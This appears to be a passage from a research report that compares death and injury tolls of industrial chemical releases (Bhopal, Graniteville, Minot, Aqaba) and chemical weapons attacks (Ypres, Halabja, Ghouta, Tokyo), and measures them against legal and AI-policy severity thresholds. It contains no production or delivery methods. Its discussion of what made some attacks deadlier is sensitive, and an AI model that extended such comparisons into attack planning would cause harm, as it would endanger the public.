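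Survivors' groups can reasonably reply that the comparison group was a poor match. In the mildly affected area, 35% of people were illiterate, against 55% in the comparison area, and housing was somewhat better. Without the leak, its residents might have had a lower death rate than the comparison group, so similar rates could hide a real effect of the gas. The study cannot rule this out, but it also cannot show that such an effect was large enough to cause thousands of deaths.

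The second assumption is that excess deaths continued for another 16 years. For the toll to rise from 12,167 at the end of 1993 to 23,000 at the end of 2009, the gas must have killed an average of about 680 more people a year. The state's Centre for Rehabilitation Studies, which monitored survivors after the ICMR left, reported 370 excess deaths in 2000. At that rate, the total for 2009 would be about 18,000, even with the disputed starting figure.

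The figure 22,917, also in this range, is better treated as another of the campaigners' estimates than as an official count. Van Meter writes that an Indian minister raised the official toll to 22,917 after a hunger strike by five survivors. But the government was still using 5,295 in court in 2023, and the Bhopal Medical Appeal traces the higher figure to a court application by campaigners.

### Later studies and effects before birth

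Later research suggests that some harm continued, but that the excess of deaths was not constant. *Survival Analysis for Cohort of Bhopal Gas Disaster Victims during 1985-2015*, published in 2023, used the four ICMR groups to compare how long people lived at different levels of exposure. Survivors had a higher risk of premature death, especially men and people aged 21 or over, according to Down To Earth's *Bhopal Gas Tragedy at 40*. The excess was greatest in the first years and then levelled off. The ICMR's summary of its clinical research similarly describes continuously diminishing mortality and illness in its first decade of data.

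The Free Press Journal's *Bhopal Gas Tragedy Victim's Clinical Analysis* reported that diabetes was five times as common among 16,305 exposed patients at the survivors' clinic as among 8,106 unexposed patients there. The ratio cannot be applied to the whole city, because all of these people had come for treatment, and the exposed and unexposed may have had different reasons for choosing this clinic.

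The usual death tolls exclude pregnancy losses. *A comparative assessment of major international disasters* reports that about half of the women in the first three months of pregnancy miscarried, the stillbirth rate tripled and deaths among newborns doubled. Sarangi cites an ICMR estimate of 3,500 excess miscarriages between 1984 and 1989. Adding these miscarriages to the toll would raise it considerably but make it hard to compare with other disasters, where investigators seldom count miscarriages.

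McCord, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2023), in *Long-term health and human capital effects of in utero exposure*, looked for effects on people who were in the womb during the leak. They used two national surveys, one with 40,786 women and 7,031 men and the other with 13,369 men. They compared people born just after the disaster with people born at other times, then checked whether the difference was larger near Bhopal than farther away. This removes influences that affected a whole birth year or a whole district equally.

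A study of the Bhopal gas leak found that the proportion of boys among babies born in 1985 fell in areas up to 100 km from the city, and that exposed men had higher cancer rates as adults. The lower proportion of boys could mean that more male fetuses died. The study provides evidence of lasting harm but does not estimate how many deaths that harm caused.

### The 2023 ruling

The dispute over numbers affects how much money survivors receive. Union Carbide paid $470 million under the 1989 settlement. In 2010 the central government filed a curative petition, a last request to correct a final judgment, arguing that the settlement had underestimated deaths and injuries. It sought another 78.4 billion rupees (about $950 million in 2023). Survivors' groups wanted the government to claim several times as much, based on their higher toll.

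Five judges of the Supreme Court of India unanimously rejected the petition on 14 March 2023 in *Union of India & Ors. versus M/s. Union Carbide Corporation & Ors* (2023). According to DW, they held that only fraud could justify setting the settlement aside and that the government had not alleged any. They also criticised the government for raising the matter so late and told it to use 500 million rupees held by the central bank for pending claims. Chemistry World's *Indian supreme court ruling effectively ends Bhopal compensation claims from Dow* described the decision as virtually ending the chance of further payments from the company. The court was deciding whether to reopen a settlement, so the dismissal is not evidence for 5,295 deaths or against a higher number.

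On the anniversary in December 2026, four organisations urged the central government to return to the Supreme Court to seek compensation for future generations, The New Indian Express reported in *42 years on, Bhopal gas tragedy survivors seek justice*. The newspaper gave the death toll as "at least 5,479".

### Defensible ranges

A range of about 2,500 to 5,000 deaths in the first days and weeks is defensible, and *Neurocognitive function in women affected by the Bhopal gas disaster* gives the same range. The official count of 2,259 is too low to be a best estimate because the records missed people. The state's figure of 3,787 is well inside the range. Even the lower end is in the thousands, so deaths alone from an industrial release have already met OpenAI's definition of severe harm. The release was 40 tonnes, so the range works out to roughly 60 to 125 deaths per tonne.

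Higher early estimates have less support. The Bhopal Medical Appeal prefers 8,000 to 10,000 deaths in the first three days, citing Amnesty International's account of 10,000 shrouds made for Hindu victims and more than 7,000 bodies burned on five pyres. The people preparing shrouds may have made more than they needed, and nobody has matched these numbers to names. A toll of 8,000 would be nearly ten times the 829 deaths in the early records for the eleven wards. Those records are too incomplete to rule out such a figure, but there is little direct evidence for it.

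The total number of deaths attributable to the gas is harder to estimate, and the evidence does not support a range narrower than about 3,000 to 15,000. The lower figure is an early toll of 2,500 plus the few hundred deaths that Van Meter gives for 1985 and 1986. The upper figure assumes a real excess of deaths in the mildly affected area, which would bring the total to about 12,000 by 1993, and a smaller number of deaths afterwards. A 2017 paper that survivors' groups cite gives a modelled estimate between the two, 8,489 deaths from 1984 to 1993. The projections of 23,000 to 25,000 would be correct only if there were both a substantial excess among the mildly exposed and a high rate of later deaths for decades, and the available data do not establish either.

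## Graniteville and other accidental releases

In 2005, a release of roughly 54 tonnes of chlorine killed nine people in Graniteville, South Carolina. The Bhopal release was smaller, at about 40 tonnes of gas, but killed thousands. Nobody seriously disputes the Graniteville death toll, and health researchers studied the survivors for years, so the accident gives much better evidence than Bhopal about how a large release affects a town.

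At about 2:40 a.m. on 6 January 2005, a freight train ran into a parked train in the centre of Graniteville, a textile town of about 7,000 people. The moving train was carrying three tank cars of chlorine, and one of them ruptured beside a mill where about 180 people were working the night shift. The US Federal Highway Administration lists the dead as six mill workers, a member of the train crew, a contractor making deliveries and one person at home. Eight died before reaching medical care, and the ninth died in hospital.

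Officials first told residents within a mile (1.6 km) to stay indoors. At 4 p.m. they told about 5,400 people to leave, and some could not go home for up to two weeks, according to *Engaging a Chemical Disaster Community*. The number of evacuees is a poor measure of harm, because officials were also worried about the two damaged chlorine cars that had not leaked.

The amount of chlorine released is less certain than the number of deaths. *Acute health effects after exposure to chlorine gas* (Van Sickle, Wenck and colleagues) gives a range of 42 to 60 US tons (38 to 54 tonnes). Most later papers use a figure near the top of this range. *Temporal Trends in Cardiovascular Hospital Discharges Following a Mass Chlorine Exposure Event* (Howell, Vena and colleagues, 2019) gives nearly 60,000 kg, probably because someone mistook 60 US tons for 60 metric tons.

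### How investigators counted the casualties

The state health department immediately began looking for casualties. It required doctors and hospitals in the area to report everyone they treated for chlorine symptoms, and asked hospitals in South Carolina and Georgia for their emergency department logs. *Rapid Assessment of Exposure to Chlorine Released from a Train Derailment* (Wenck, Van Sickle and colleagues, 2007) describes this first survey, which several agencies carried out together. Van Sickle and colleagues then read the hospital records and autopsy reports. They included patients admitted between 6 and 10 January and excluded one first admitted 25 days after the accident.

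The number of known patients grew as reports came in. Five days after the accident, Werner (2005) reported in the South Carolina newspaper *The State* that 234 people had gone to hospital. By late January the count was 529, according to *Public Health Consequences from Hazardous Substances Acutely Released During Rail Transit*, a report from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Emergency departments had examined 511 of these people, and doctors had treated the other 18 in their offices. Van Sickle and colleagues eventually identified 597 people who had sought care at least once.

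The reported number of hospital admissions varied much less. The CDC counted 69 at seven hospitals, and Van Sickle and colleagues counted 71 at nine. Howell and colleagues give 72, which may include the late admission that Van Sickle and colleagues excluded.

A few differences between the published figures come from copying errors. *Respiratory symptoms and lung function 8–10 months after community exposure* (Clark, Chanda and colleagues, 2013) describes 529 people as treated and released, but the CDC's 529 included the 69 who stayed in hospital. *The Immediate Pulmonary Disease Pattern following Exposure to High Concentrations of Chlorine* (Balte, Clark and colleagues, 2013) reports that 23 patients needed a ventilator, while Van Sickle and colleagues found seven. The lower number is more credible because it comes from a review of all the admitted patients' records. The higher number may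 come from confusion with the 25 patients in intensive care.

The largest published total, from the 2013 paper by Clark and colleagues, is 1,384 "known casualties", more than twice the number who sought care in the first counts. *Ophthalmic Manifestations of Chlorine Gas Exposure*, a review of eye injuries, lists 311 people treated by local physicians and 220 with mild symptoms who did not seek treatment, in addition to the 529. These groups total 1,060 people. The rest of the 1,384 may have come forward later through a state health registry, which enrolled 958 people, some of whom had probably been patients already. Such a total is useful for planning follow-up care but includes many people with slight injuries.

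The Californian and New York laws set a threshold of more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. Whether Graniteville would pass it depends on how serious injury is defined. Counting all 71 admitted patients, plus the eight people who died before reaching care, gives 79, which is above the threshold. If only intensive care counts as serious injury, the total is 33. A medical definition would count the 41 admitted patients whose blood oxygen was poor enough to meet the criteria for acute lung injury or its more severe form, acute respiratory distress syndrome. Adding the deaths makes 49 or 50, just below the threshold, depending on whether the patient who died in hospital was one of the 41. On any of these definitions, Graniteville falls far short of OpenAI's threshold of thousands killed or gravely injured.

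### The survivors' health

Most patients who reached hospital alive recovered quickly. Hospitals admitted 71 patients, of whom 70 survived, and the median stay was four days. The seven patients on ventilators needed them for a median of six days. Van Sickle and colleagues also found that most deaths occurred within hours of exposure, so counting deaths over several weeks would not have changed the total much.

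Researchers then looked for lasting harm. In *Follow-Up Assessment of Health Consequences after a Chlorine Release*, Duncan, Drociuk and colleagues (2011) resurveyed people from the first assessment after five months, mainly to find out what care they needed. Clark and colleagues examined a different group eight to ten months after the accident. They invited people from the state registry who had been within a mile of the derailment, and 259 of the 324 invited took part.

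Of the 220 people who gave usable results in a breathing test, 67% had at least one abnormal measurement, meaning one below the level that 95% of healthy people exceed. Half of the 220 reported a cough, wheeze or other breathing symptom that had started after the accident and had not gone away. Sixty-five people had abnormal results but no symptoms, so a questionnaire alone would have missed them.

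These percentages cannot be applied to the whole town, because the participants had called a hotline about their exposure and made up less than 5% of the people living within a mile. They were also older than the patients who had received immediate care, and 18% had been diagnosed with chronic lung disease before the accident. Nobody had tested the participants' lungs before the accident, so Clark and colleagues could not establish how much of the damage came from chlorine.

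The mill's health records provide better evidence. *Lung Function before and after a Large Chlorine Gas Release in Graniteville* (Clark, Karmaus and colleagues, 2016) analysed 7,332 breathing tests of 1,807 workers from the four years before the accident and the 18 months after it. The tests measured how much air a worker could breathe out in one second, as a percentage of the amount expected for someone of the same age, sex and height. The average was 4.2 percentage points lower in the year of the accident than in the year before. One measure of lung capacity partly recovered in the second year, but another continued to decline, and more workers than before were losing lung function unusually fast.

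Because the researchers had results from before the release, existing lung disease cannot explain the drop. But the average covers all the workers in the records, and only about 180 people were in the mill that night. Losses could therefore have been much larger among the workers who inhaled the most gas.

The evidence on high blood pressure is weaker. Howell and colleagues used a model of where the gas had spread to choose seven postal districts with about 45,000 residents, then examined hospital records from 2000 to 2014. The yearly rate of hospital visits that included a diagnosis of high blood pressure rose from an average of 119.3 per 10,000 people before the accident to 176.0 afterwards. Visits for heart attacks and coronary heart disease fell over the same period.

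Much of the rise may have been unrelated to chlorine. The rate was already increasing by about 5.2 per 10,000 a year before 2005. The midpoints of the two periods are seven and a half years apart, so if that trend had continued, the average would have risen by about 39 per 10,000, or roughly two-thirds of the increase that Howell and colleagues found. Five years of data are too few to measure the earlier trend reliably, so the share could be much smaller or larger.

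The mill also closed less than two years after the accident, leaving more than 1,600 workers without jobs or health insurance. People without insurance often go to an emergency department for problems a family doctor would otherwise treat, and emergency visits account for most of the increase. The records did not identify individual patients, so Howell and colleagues could not check whether those with high blood pressure had inhaled any chlorine.

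None of these studies adds later deaths to the original nine. Later deaths are possible, because the most common pattern of lung damage in the screening eight to ten months after the accident is associated with a higher death rate in the general population. But there is no dispute over later deaths like the one about Bhopal.

### Other chlorine and ammonia releases

Larger chlorine releases have not always caused more deaths. In August 2016 a newly loaded railcar cracked at a chemical plant in West Virginia, then owned by the Axiall Corporation, and lost its whole load of about 81 tonnes. Nobody died, although this was one and a half times the amount released at Graniteville. In June 2022 a tank holding about 25 tonnes, roughly half the Graniteville amount, fell from a crane at the port of Aqaba in Jordan. The release killed 13 people, more than died at Graniteville, and injured more than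 250.

Two trains collided at Macdona, Texas, in June 2004, and about 41 tonnes of chlorine escaped from a punctured car. The CDC counted 44 casualties, including three deaths, and seven hospital admissions. It attributed the train conductor's death to the impact and the deaths of two elderly residents to chlorine. The National Transportation Safety Board's *Train Collision Near Macdona, Texas Subject of Public Meeting* (2006) attributed all three deaths to chlorine. The board's account is probably more reliable because it came two years after the accident and followed a full investigation.

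The amount of chlorine that people could have inhaled at Macdona is also unclear. According to the CDC, at least two-thirds of it reacted with spilled sodium hydroxide to form bleach. If so, no more than about 14 tonnes spread as gas.

A release at Festus, Missouri, in August 2002 caused more injuries than Macdona but no deaths. A hose failed while workers were unloading a railcar at a chemical plant, injuring 67 people. Hospitals admitted two of them and sent the other 65 home after treatment. The CDC estimated that 7.7 tonnes of chlorine escaped, but the US Chemical Safety Board later put the release at about 22 tonnes.

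Some of the largest releases have involved ammonia, which is less toxic than chlorine. On 18 January 2002 a train derailed just outside Minot, North Dakota, and five ammonia cars broke open. About 146,700 gallons escaped at once, according to an NTSB synopsis (2004). That is roughly 350 tonnes, more than six times the mass released at Graniteville. About 11,600 people were in the area the cloud affected. NTSB's *Derailment of Canadian Pacific Railway Freight Train 292-16* (2004) records one death, 11 serious injuries and 322 minor ones.

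Smaller ammonia accidents can kill as many people as Minot did. In February 2001, ammonia leaked in a rail yard at Red Deer, Canada, and overcame a person crossing the tracks. The Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Railway Investigation Report R01E0009* records that this person died and that 34 others went to hospital, were treated and went home.

Recent releases have also varied in how many people they harmed. In July 2024 a train derailed near Bordulac, a small settlement in North Dakota, and three of its ammonia cars tore open. Nobody reported an injury, and officials evacuated one home, according to NTSB's *Canadian Pacific Kansas City Railroad Derailment with Subsequent Hazardous Materials Release* (2026). In August 2025 chlorine leaked from a water treatment station on Iraq's Najaf–Karbala road, which was crowded with pilgrims. More than 600 of them needed treatment for breathing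 problems, and the health ministry said all had left hospital.

### Releases missing from lists of disasters

People who write about chemical accidents usually know about Bhopal, Graniteville and Aqaba, but fewer have heard of Bordulac, because deaths attract news coverage and official inquiries. A list of famous accidents therefore leaves out most of the releases that killed nobody, and this selection bias makes a typical release look far deadlier than it is.

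The CDC report summarises a register in which 16 state health departments recorded chemical releases between 1999 and 2004, whether or not anyone was hurt. Of the 1,165 releases from trains, only 46 (4%) injured anybody. These 46 caused 271 casualties, including four deaths. Festus and Macdona account for 111 of the casualties and apparently three of the deaths, which leaves one death among the other 1,163 releases.

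Few people who lived near a release were hurt. The CDC had population data for 938 of the releases, and 185,801 people lived within a quarter of a mile (400 m) of them. Even if every casualty in the register had lived that close, about 680 residents would have been unharmed for each one injured.

These numbers are also biased, because three-quarters of the releases involved less than 70 gallons and only 11 involved chlorine gas. The chance that a ruptured chlorine car will injure somebody must therefore be much higher than 4%. A fairer comparison is with the largest tenth of the releases, those above 2,200 gallons. There were probably more than 100 of these, and together they caused at most four deaths. This comparison is still imperfect, because many of the chemicals were liquids such as sulfuric acid, which do not spread as chlorine does.

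The register also leaves out the accidents at Minot and Graniteville. North Dakota, where Minot is, did not take part. Neither did South Carolina, where the Graniteville accident happened six days after the period ended. Including the two accidents would raise the number of deaths from four to 14. When deaths are this rare, a single accident can greatly change the average. A register that covers only some states and years can therefore understate the danger, just as a list of disasters overstates it.

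### Deaths per tonne

One way to compare accidents of different sizes is to divide the deaths by the mass of chemical released:

deaths per tonne = deaths in the accident ÷ tonnes released

The British safety specialist V. C. Marshall developed the mortality index, the number of deaths per tonne of material, in the 1970s and 1980s from records of past explosions and toxic releases. He described it in his book *Major Chemical Hazards* (1987). Graniteville had 9 deaths from 54 tonnes, or about 0.17 deaths per tonne. For Bhopal, a release of 40 tonnes gives 50 deaths per tonne with the lowest published toll of about 2,000, and 625 with the highest of about 25,000.

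| Release | Chemical | Tonnes released | Deaths | Deaths per tonne |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minot, 2002 | Ammonia | About 350 | 1 | 0.003 |
| Festus, 2002 | Chlorine | 8 to 22 | 0 | 0 |
| Macdona, 2004 | Chlorine | 41 | 3 | 0.07 |
| Graniteville, 2005 | Chlorine | 54 | 9 | 0.17 |
| Axiall, 2016 | Chlorine | 81 | 0 | 0 |
| Aqaba, 2022 | Chlorine | 25 | 13 | 0.5 |
| Bhopal, 1984, lowest toll | Methyl isocyanate | 40 | 2,000 | 50 |
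| Bhopal, 1984, highest toll | Methyl isocyanate | 40 | 25,000 | 625 |

Bhopal's ratio is between 300 and 3,750 times Graniteville's. The upper figure is not a fair comparison because it includes decades of estimated later deaths, while Graniteville's nine victims all died on the day of the release or soon after. Even the lower figure is a large difference, partly because methyl isocyanate is more toxic than chlorine and partly because far more people were exposed at Bhopal. At least 100,000 people lived in the Bhopal districts that the gas crossed, while all of Graniteville had about 7,000 residents.

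Toxicity cannot explain the differences between the chlorine accidents. Their ratios run from zero to about 0.5, and the largest chlorine release in the table, Axiall, killed no one. It would have killed 13 or 14 people at Graniteville's ratio and about 42 at Aqaba's.

The number of deaths per tonne is uncertain even for a single accident. Using the low estimate of 38 tonnes for Graniteville raises it from 0.17 to 0.24. For Macdona, it is 0.05 with the CDC's two chlorine deaths and the whole 41 tonnes, but 0.22 with the NTSB's three deaths and only the 14 tonnes that may have spread as gas. Chance also matters when so few people die. An accident that would kill nine people on average could easily kill anywhere from about four to 17, or roughly 0.08 to 0.32 deaths per tonne for a 54-tonne release.

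Averaging several accidents reduces the effect of chance, but the result depends on which accidents are included. Graniteville, Macdona and Aqaba together released 120 tonnes of chlorine and killed 25 people, or 0.21 deaths per tonne. Adding Axiall and Festus, which killed nobody, raises the total to 223 tonnes, using the larger estimate for Festus, and lowers the average to 0.11. A complete record of large chlorine releases would probably lower it further.

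The mass of chemical released predicts deaths poorly because it doesn't reflect how many people are nearby. Six of Graniteville's nine dead worked at one mill beside the track. If the same car had released its 54 tonnes in open country a few kilometres away, it could have killed one person or nobody. Deaths also depend on the weather, how quickly the chemical escapes and whether patients get treatment in time. A larger release can reach more people under the same conditions, but across real accidents, differences in these factors easily outweigh the effect of size.

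Multiplying a tank's contents by the deaths per tonne released in a past accident is therefore an unsound way to predict deaths, because the result depends on which accident is used and the calculation gives no basis for choosing one. A full chlorine railcar of the type at Graniteville holds about 82 tonnes. For that amount, Axiall's ratio gives no deaths, Macdona's six, Graniteville's 14 and Aqaba's about 43. Mistakenly using Bhopal's lowest ratio would give 4,100.

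The method also assumes that everything in the tank escapes. At Graniteville the ruptured car lost about half to two-thirds of its chlorine and the other two cars lost none, so less than a quarter of the chlorine on the train reached the air. Deaths per tonne can describe an accident once investigators have established how many people died and how much gas escaped. An estimate for a hypothetical release also has to account for how the gas would spread and how many people would inhale it.

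## Death tolls of chemical weapons attacks

States carried out every chemical weapons attack known to have killed about a thousand people or more. Non-state groups have also used chemicals many times, but most of their attacks killed nobody. Even Aum Shinrikyo, a wealthy Japanese cult with its own chemists, killed only 13 people by the usual count when it released sarin on the Tokyo subway.

The table gives published estimates for seven well-known attacks. The last column mixes different kinds of count, because few sources separate serious injuries from slight ones.

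| Attack | Attacker | Chemical | Deaths | Injured or treated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ypres, 1915 | German army | Chlorine | 800 to 5,000 | 2,000 to 10,000 |
| Halabja, 1988 | Iraqi air force | Mustard and nerve agents | 3,200 to 5,000 | 7,000 to 10,000 |
| Matsumoto, 1994 | Aum Shinrikyo | Sarin | 7 or 8 | About 600 |
| Tokyo, 1995 | Aum Shinrikyo | Sarin | 12 to 14 | About 5,500 |
| Ghouta, 2013 | Syrian government forces | Sarin | 281 to 1,460 | 3,600 to 5,935 |
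| Khan Shaykhun, 2017 | Syrian government forces | Sarin | 80 to 100 | 300 to 541 |
| Douma, 2018 | Syrian government forces | Chlorine | 43 | Dozens to hundreds |

### Ypres and Halabja

The German chlorine attack near Ypres on 22 April 1915 has no agreed death toll. Allied accounts from the war gave 15,000 casualties, including 5,000 deaths, and writers still repeat these numbers. Later historians have suggested roughly 800 to 1,400 deaths and 2,000 to 3,000 injuries. The French army could not count its dead accurately because its troops fled the gas and the Germans occupied the ground where many of the bodies lay. Allied governments also had a propaganda motive for accepting a high figure. *Influence of Chlorinating Agents on the Formation of Stable Biomarkers in Hair* (Martz, Wittwer and colleagues, 2022) mentions only "thousands of injuries and deaths", which fits either estimate.

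Even the lower estimate is far above the toll of any chlorine accident in the previous section. About 160 tonnes were released, so 800 to 1,400 deaths is 5 to 9 deaths per tonne, compared with 0.17 at Graniteville. Both releases were chlorine, but at Ypres thousands of soldiers without gas masks were close to the release.

On 16 March 1988, near the end of the Iran–Iraq War, Iraqi aircraft attacked the Kurdish town of Halabja with mustard and nerve agents. Kurdish authorities put the death toll at 5,000, and some estimates with less support reach 7,000. Human Rights Watch reported that interviews with survivors had produced the names of about 3,200 of the dead. That figure is better treated as a minimum, because the town was crowded with people from nearby villages, whole families died together, many survivors fled to Iran, and others buried the dead in mass graves before anyone could make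 a list.

Halabja is usually described as the deadliest chemical attack on civilians. It killed 3,200 to 5,000 people, about as many as the 2,500 to 5,000 who died in the first days and weeks after the Bhopal leak.

### Ghouta

On 21 August 2013, rockets carrying sarin hit Eastern and Western Ghouta, opposition-held suburbs of Damascus. United Nations inspectors confirmed the use of sarin but did not publish a death toll, so the estimates come from governments, medical charities and Syrian monitoring groups. AP's *Wide range of death tolls in alleged Syria gassing*, written within weeks of the attack, compares several of them. The Open Society Justice Initiative's *Eastern and Western Ghouta Sarin Attack* (2020), which summarises a criminal complaint in Germany, adds others. The Syrian Network for Human Rights' *The Twelfth Anniversary of the Largest Chemical Attack in Syria* (2025) gives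 the most detailed recent figure.

| Who counted | Deaths | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| French intelligence | 281 | Deaths it could confirm from videos |
| British intelligence | At least 350 | Not explained |
| Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF) | 355 | Doctors' reports from three hospitals |
| Syrian Observatory for Human Rights | 502 | Victims identified by name |
| Violations Documentation Center | 818 | Its database of deaths |
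| Syrian Network for Human Rights | 1,144 | Its records of deaths from suffocation |
| United States government | 1,429 | Preliminary intelligence assessment |
| Syrian National Coalition (opposition) | At least 1,460 | Reports from clinics |

The lowest figures are minimums. MSF's figure of 355 covers only deaths among about 3,600 patients at three hospitals it supported, so it leaves out people who died at home or in other hospitals. The French figure of 281 includes only deaths that analysts could confirm from videos. The Observatory's 502 was a running total from the first weeks after the attack.

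The highest figures are harder to check. John Kerry, the US secretary of state, did not explain how officials had arrived at 1,429. The opposition coalition claimed at least 1,460 deaths, but the list of victims given to AP had only 395 names, some of them incomplete. A man who described himself as the spokesman for 17 clinics and field hospitals said the total could be slightly off because clinics might have counted some victims twice when they were moved. The coalition did not respond to requests for further explanation.

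The number of children also casts doubt on the American total. US officials counted 426 children among the dead, while the Syrian Network for Human Rights counts 99. The Violations Documentation Center reports that 13% of the dead were children, which implies about 106. The two Syrian groups' totals differ by more than 300, but their figures for children are close, so the American count of children is probably too high. The American total could still be about right if officials misjudged the ages of some victims.

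France also gave a figure of about 1,500 deaths, which the Open Society Justice Initiative says came from a model of the attack's impact. But the French text quoted in The Christian Science Monitor's *Syrian chemical weapons claims* attributes the 1,500 to counts from several other sources and mentions the model separately, so it is unclear how much independent support the model provides for the figure.

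Heavy conventional bombardment followed the chemical strikes on Eastern Ghouta and also killed people. Anyone counting the dead had to separate victims of sarin from victims of shelling, often using reports from overwhelmed clinics.

A range of about 800 to 1,450 deaths is defensible. The lower end is close to the Violations Documentation Center's total, and the upper end allows for deaths that local monitors missed. In May 2026, the Syrian Network for Human Rights (2026) still gave 1,144 deaths and about 5,935 injured.

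Even the top of this range is below 2,000, the lowest number that "thousands" could reasonably mean in OpenAI's definition of severe harm. But the definition also includes grave injuries, so Ghouta, with 1,144 deaths, would meet it if about 860 of the 5,935 injured had grave injuries. That is plausible, but none of these sources establishes it. Halabja would meet the definition on deaths alone.

### Khan Shaykhun and Douma

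The other two Syrian attacks in the table killed far fewer people, and their death tolls are less uncertain. On 4 April 2017, an air strike released sarin in the town of Khan Shaykhun. The French Foreign Ministry's *National evaluation* gives more than 80 deaths. The opposition-run health directorate in Idlib province counted at least 89 deaths and more than 541 injured, and other estimates of the death toll are around 100. A toll of 80 would pass the Californian and New York threshold of more than 50 people killed or seriously injured.

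In Douma, near Damascus, the main dispute was about the cause of death. Two chlorine cylinders hit residential buildings on 7 April 2018. *Nowhere to Hide* (Schneider and Lütkefend, 2019) reports at least 43 deaths and hundreds of injuries. The Syrian and Russian governments claimed that opposition groups had staged the incident. OPCW inspectors reached the site two weeks later, after residents had buried the dead. In January 2023, OPCW investigators found reasonable grounds to believe that the Syrian air force had dropped the cylinders and killed 43 people, whom they had identified by name.

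### The 336 attacks in Syria

Douma was exceptional because most chlorine attacks in Syria killed few people or none. Schneider and Lütkefend, researchers at the Global Public Policy Institute, reviewed 498 reports of chemical attacks between December 2012 and April 2018. They accepted 336, requiring at least one highly reliable source or two independent secondary sources for each. They attributed about 98% of the 336 attacks to the Syrian government and the rest to Islamic State.

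They also give 188 direct deaths and more than 5,000 injuries from chlorine attacks alone. Martz and colleagues cite the same study but make the death toll appear to cover all 336 attacks, writing that "the attacks resulted in over 180 direct fatalities" just after mentioning the 336. That toll is too low for all 336, which include the sarin attacks on Ghouta and Khan Shaykhun, because Ghouta alone killed several times as many people.

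Schneider and Lütkefend count at least 227 chlorine attacks since August 2013. They also attribute 89% of attacks to chlorine, which would be about 299 of the 336. But their chart shows this as a share of only the attacks with an identified chemical, and their list marks many others as unknown. The average is therefore about 0.8 deaths per chlorine attack with the count of 227, or 0.6 with 299.

Even these averages overstate the typical toll. If the 188 deaths include the 43 at Douma, the other 226 attacks killed 145 people, or about 0.6 per attack. In a 2020 update, *The Syrian Regime's Approach to Chemical Warfare*, Schneider and Lütkefend raised the number of accepted attacks to 349 and wrote that the vast majority of chlorine attacks cause few deaths or none. The Center for Strategic and International Studies claims that Syria's government used chlorine nearly 350 times, but it probably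 confused chlorine attacks with all chemical attacks, since the total of 349 includes sarin and mustard attacks.

The count of 188 comes from medical workers and first responders, who may have missed people who died before reaching help. Lütkefend and Schneider (2020) explain in *Methodology* that they used the most reliable source when casualty reports differed, and that they assume a high error in the number of injured. Missed deaths could raise the average for chlorine somewhat, but local doctors and monitoring groups probably would not have overlooked many attacks as deadly as Douma.

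The totals for all chemicals are very different because of Ghouta. The Syrian Network for Human Rights attributes 1,514 deaths and 11,080 injuries to 217 government attacks, an average of seven deaths each. About 76% of those deaths occurred at Ghouta. The remaining attacks, including Khan Shaykhun, killed 370 people, or about 1.7 each. Roughly 90% of the attacks that Schneider and Lütkefend accepted took place after Ghouta.

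The two organisations' averages are not fully comparable, because they define an attack differently. The Syrian Network for Human Rights describes Ghouta as four simultaneous attacks, while Schneider and Lütkefend list two for that date. Counting the same bombardment as more attacks lowers the average deaths per attack.

Investigators are still confirming individual incidents. In January 2026 the OPCW first attributed an October 2016 chlorine attack near a field hospital outside Kafr Zeita to the Syrian government. The attack injured at least 35 people, according to AFP's *Assad forces injured 35 in 2016 chlorine attack* (2026). Schneider and Lütkefend had already listed a chlorine attack on the town in October 2016.

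### Ukraine and Sudan

Reports from Ukraine also describe many uses of chemicals and few direct deaths. In July 2025 the Dutch defence minister said that investigators had linked at least three Ukrainian deaths to Russian chemical weapons, and that more than 2,500 people injured on the battlefield had reported symptoms to Ukrainian health authorities. Ukraine has alleged that Russia has used chemical weapons thousands of times since the full-scale invasion, which Russia denies. The OPCW has confirmed that samples from the front contained the riot control agent CS, but has not said who used it.

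The figure of three deaths includes only deaths from poisoning. It excludes soldiers killed by bullets or shells during a gas attack, even if the gas had made them easier to hit, so the military effect may be larger.

There is still no official casualty count for Sudan. The United States announced in May 2025 that it had determined the Sudanese government used chemical weapons in 2024, but it did not publish a casualty total. Only witness accounts describe the 20 or so workers who had trouble breathing at the Al-Jaili refinery.

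### Aum Shinrikyo

Aum Shinrikyo had far more money and technical skill than most groups that have tried to use chemical weapons. It had thousands of followers, including trained scientists. A US Senate inquiry estimated its assets at about $1 billion, though such holdings are hard to value. The group made its own nerve agent and used it in two major attacks on the public.

The group released sarin in a residential part of the city of Matsumoto on 27 June 1994. Seven people died soon afterwards. Local doctors estimated that about 600 residents and rescuers developed symptoms, and hospitals admitted 58 of them. The death toll is eight if it includes a woman who never recovered and died in 2008.

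The Tokyo attack followed on 20 March 1995. For years the reported death toll was 12. The usual figure is now 13, and some reports give 14 because they include a woman who died in 2020 after living with severe disabilities since the attack. The figures differ because reports use different cut-off dates and make different decisions about which deaths the attack caused. These differences are small compared with the uncertainty over the death toll at Ghouta.

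The number of injured is much less certain. About 5,500 people sought care, but most had slight symptoms or none. A commonly cited hospital breakdown lists 17 people in critical condition, 37 in severe condition and 984 with moderate symptoms. The critical and severe cases total 54, so the Tokyo attack would narrowly pass the American state threshold even without counting people who died before reaching hospital. It would fall well below OpenAI's threshold unless moderate symptoms counted as grave injury, and even then the total would be only about 1,050.

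Aum killed a much smaller share of the people it affected than the Iraqi and Syrian forces did. In Tokyo about 420 people sought care for every death, compared with about ten MSF patients for every death at Ghouta. The comparison exaggerates the difference, because many people in Tokyo went to hospital as a precaution and Ghouta's patients had far fewer doctors and medicines. But even among the roughly 1,040 people in Tokyo with at least moderate symptoms, there were about 80 patients for every death.

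Unlike Aum, Iraq and Syria could deliver chemicals with aircraft and artillery, which was an important difference. Military delivery does not guarantee a high death toll, as the chlorine attacks in Syria show, but no group without it has come close to the toll at Ghouta or Halabja.

Aum is the only well-documented case of a non-state group making a nerve agent and killing several people with it, and one case is too few to establish an upper limit on the deaths such a group could cause. An official American planning scenario describes a nerve agent attack that kills thousands, but no nerve agent attack by a non-state group has killed that many. Aum had both money and chemists, and they were not enough for it to do so.

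### Chlorine bombings in Iraq

In 2006 and 2007 insurgents in Iraq used chlorine together with explosives, so the total number of deaths does not show how many people the gas killed. Jones, Wills and Kang (2010), in *Chlorine Gas*, a medical review, describe several of the attacks in 2007:

| Date in 2007 | Deaths | People injured or treated |
|---|---|---|
| 20 February | 5, from the blast | More than 140 treated for chlorine exposure |
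| 21 February | 2, cause not separated | More than 30 with breathing symptoms |
| 16 March (three attacks) | Not given | More than 350 casualties from exposure |
| 6 April | 30, cause not separated | More than 50 with breathing symptoms |

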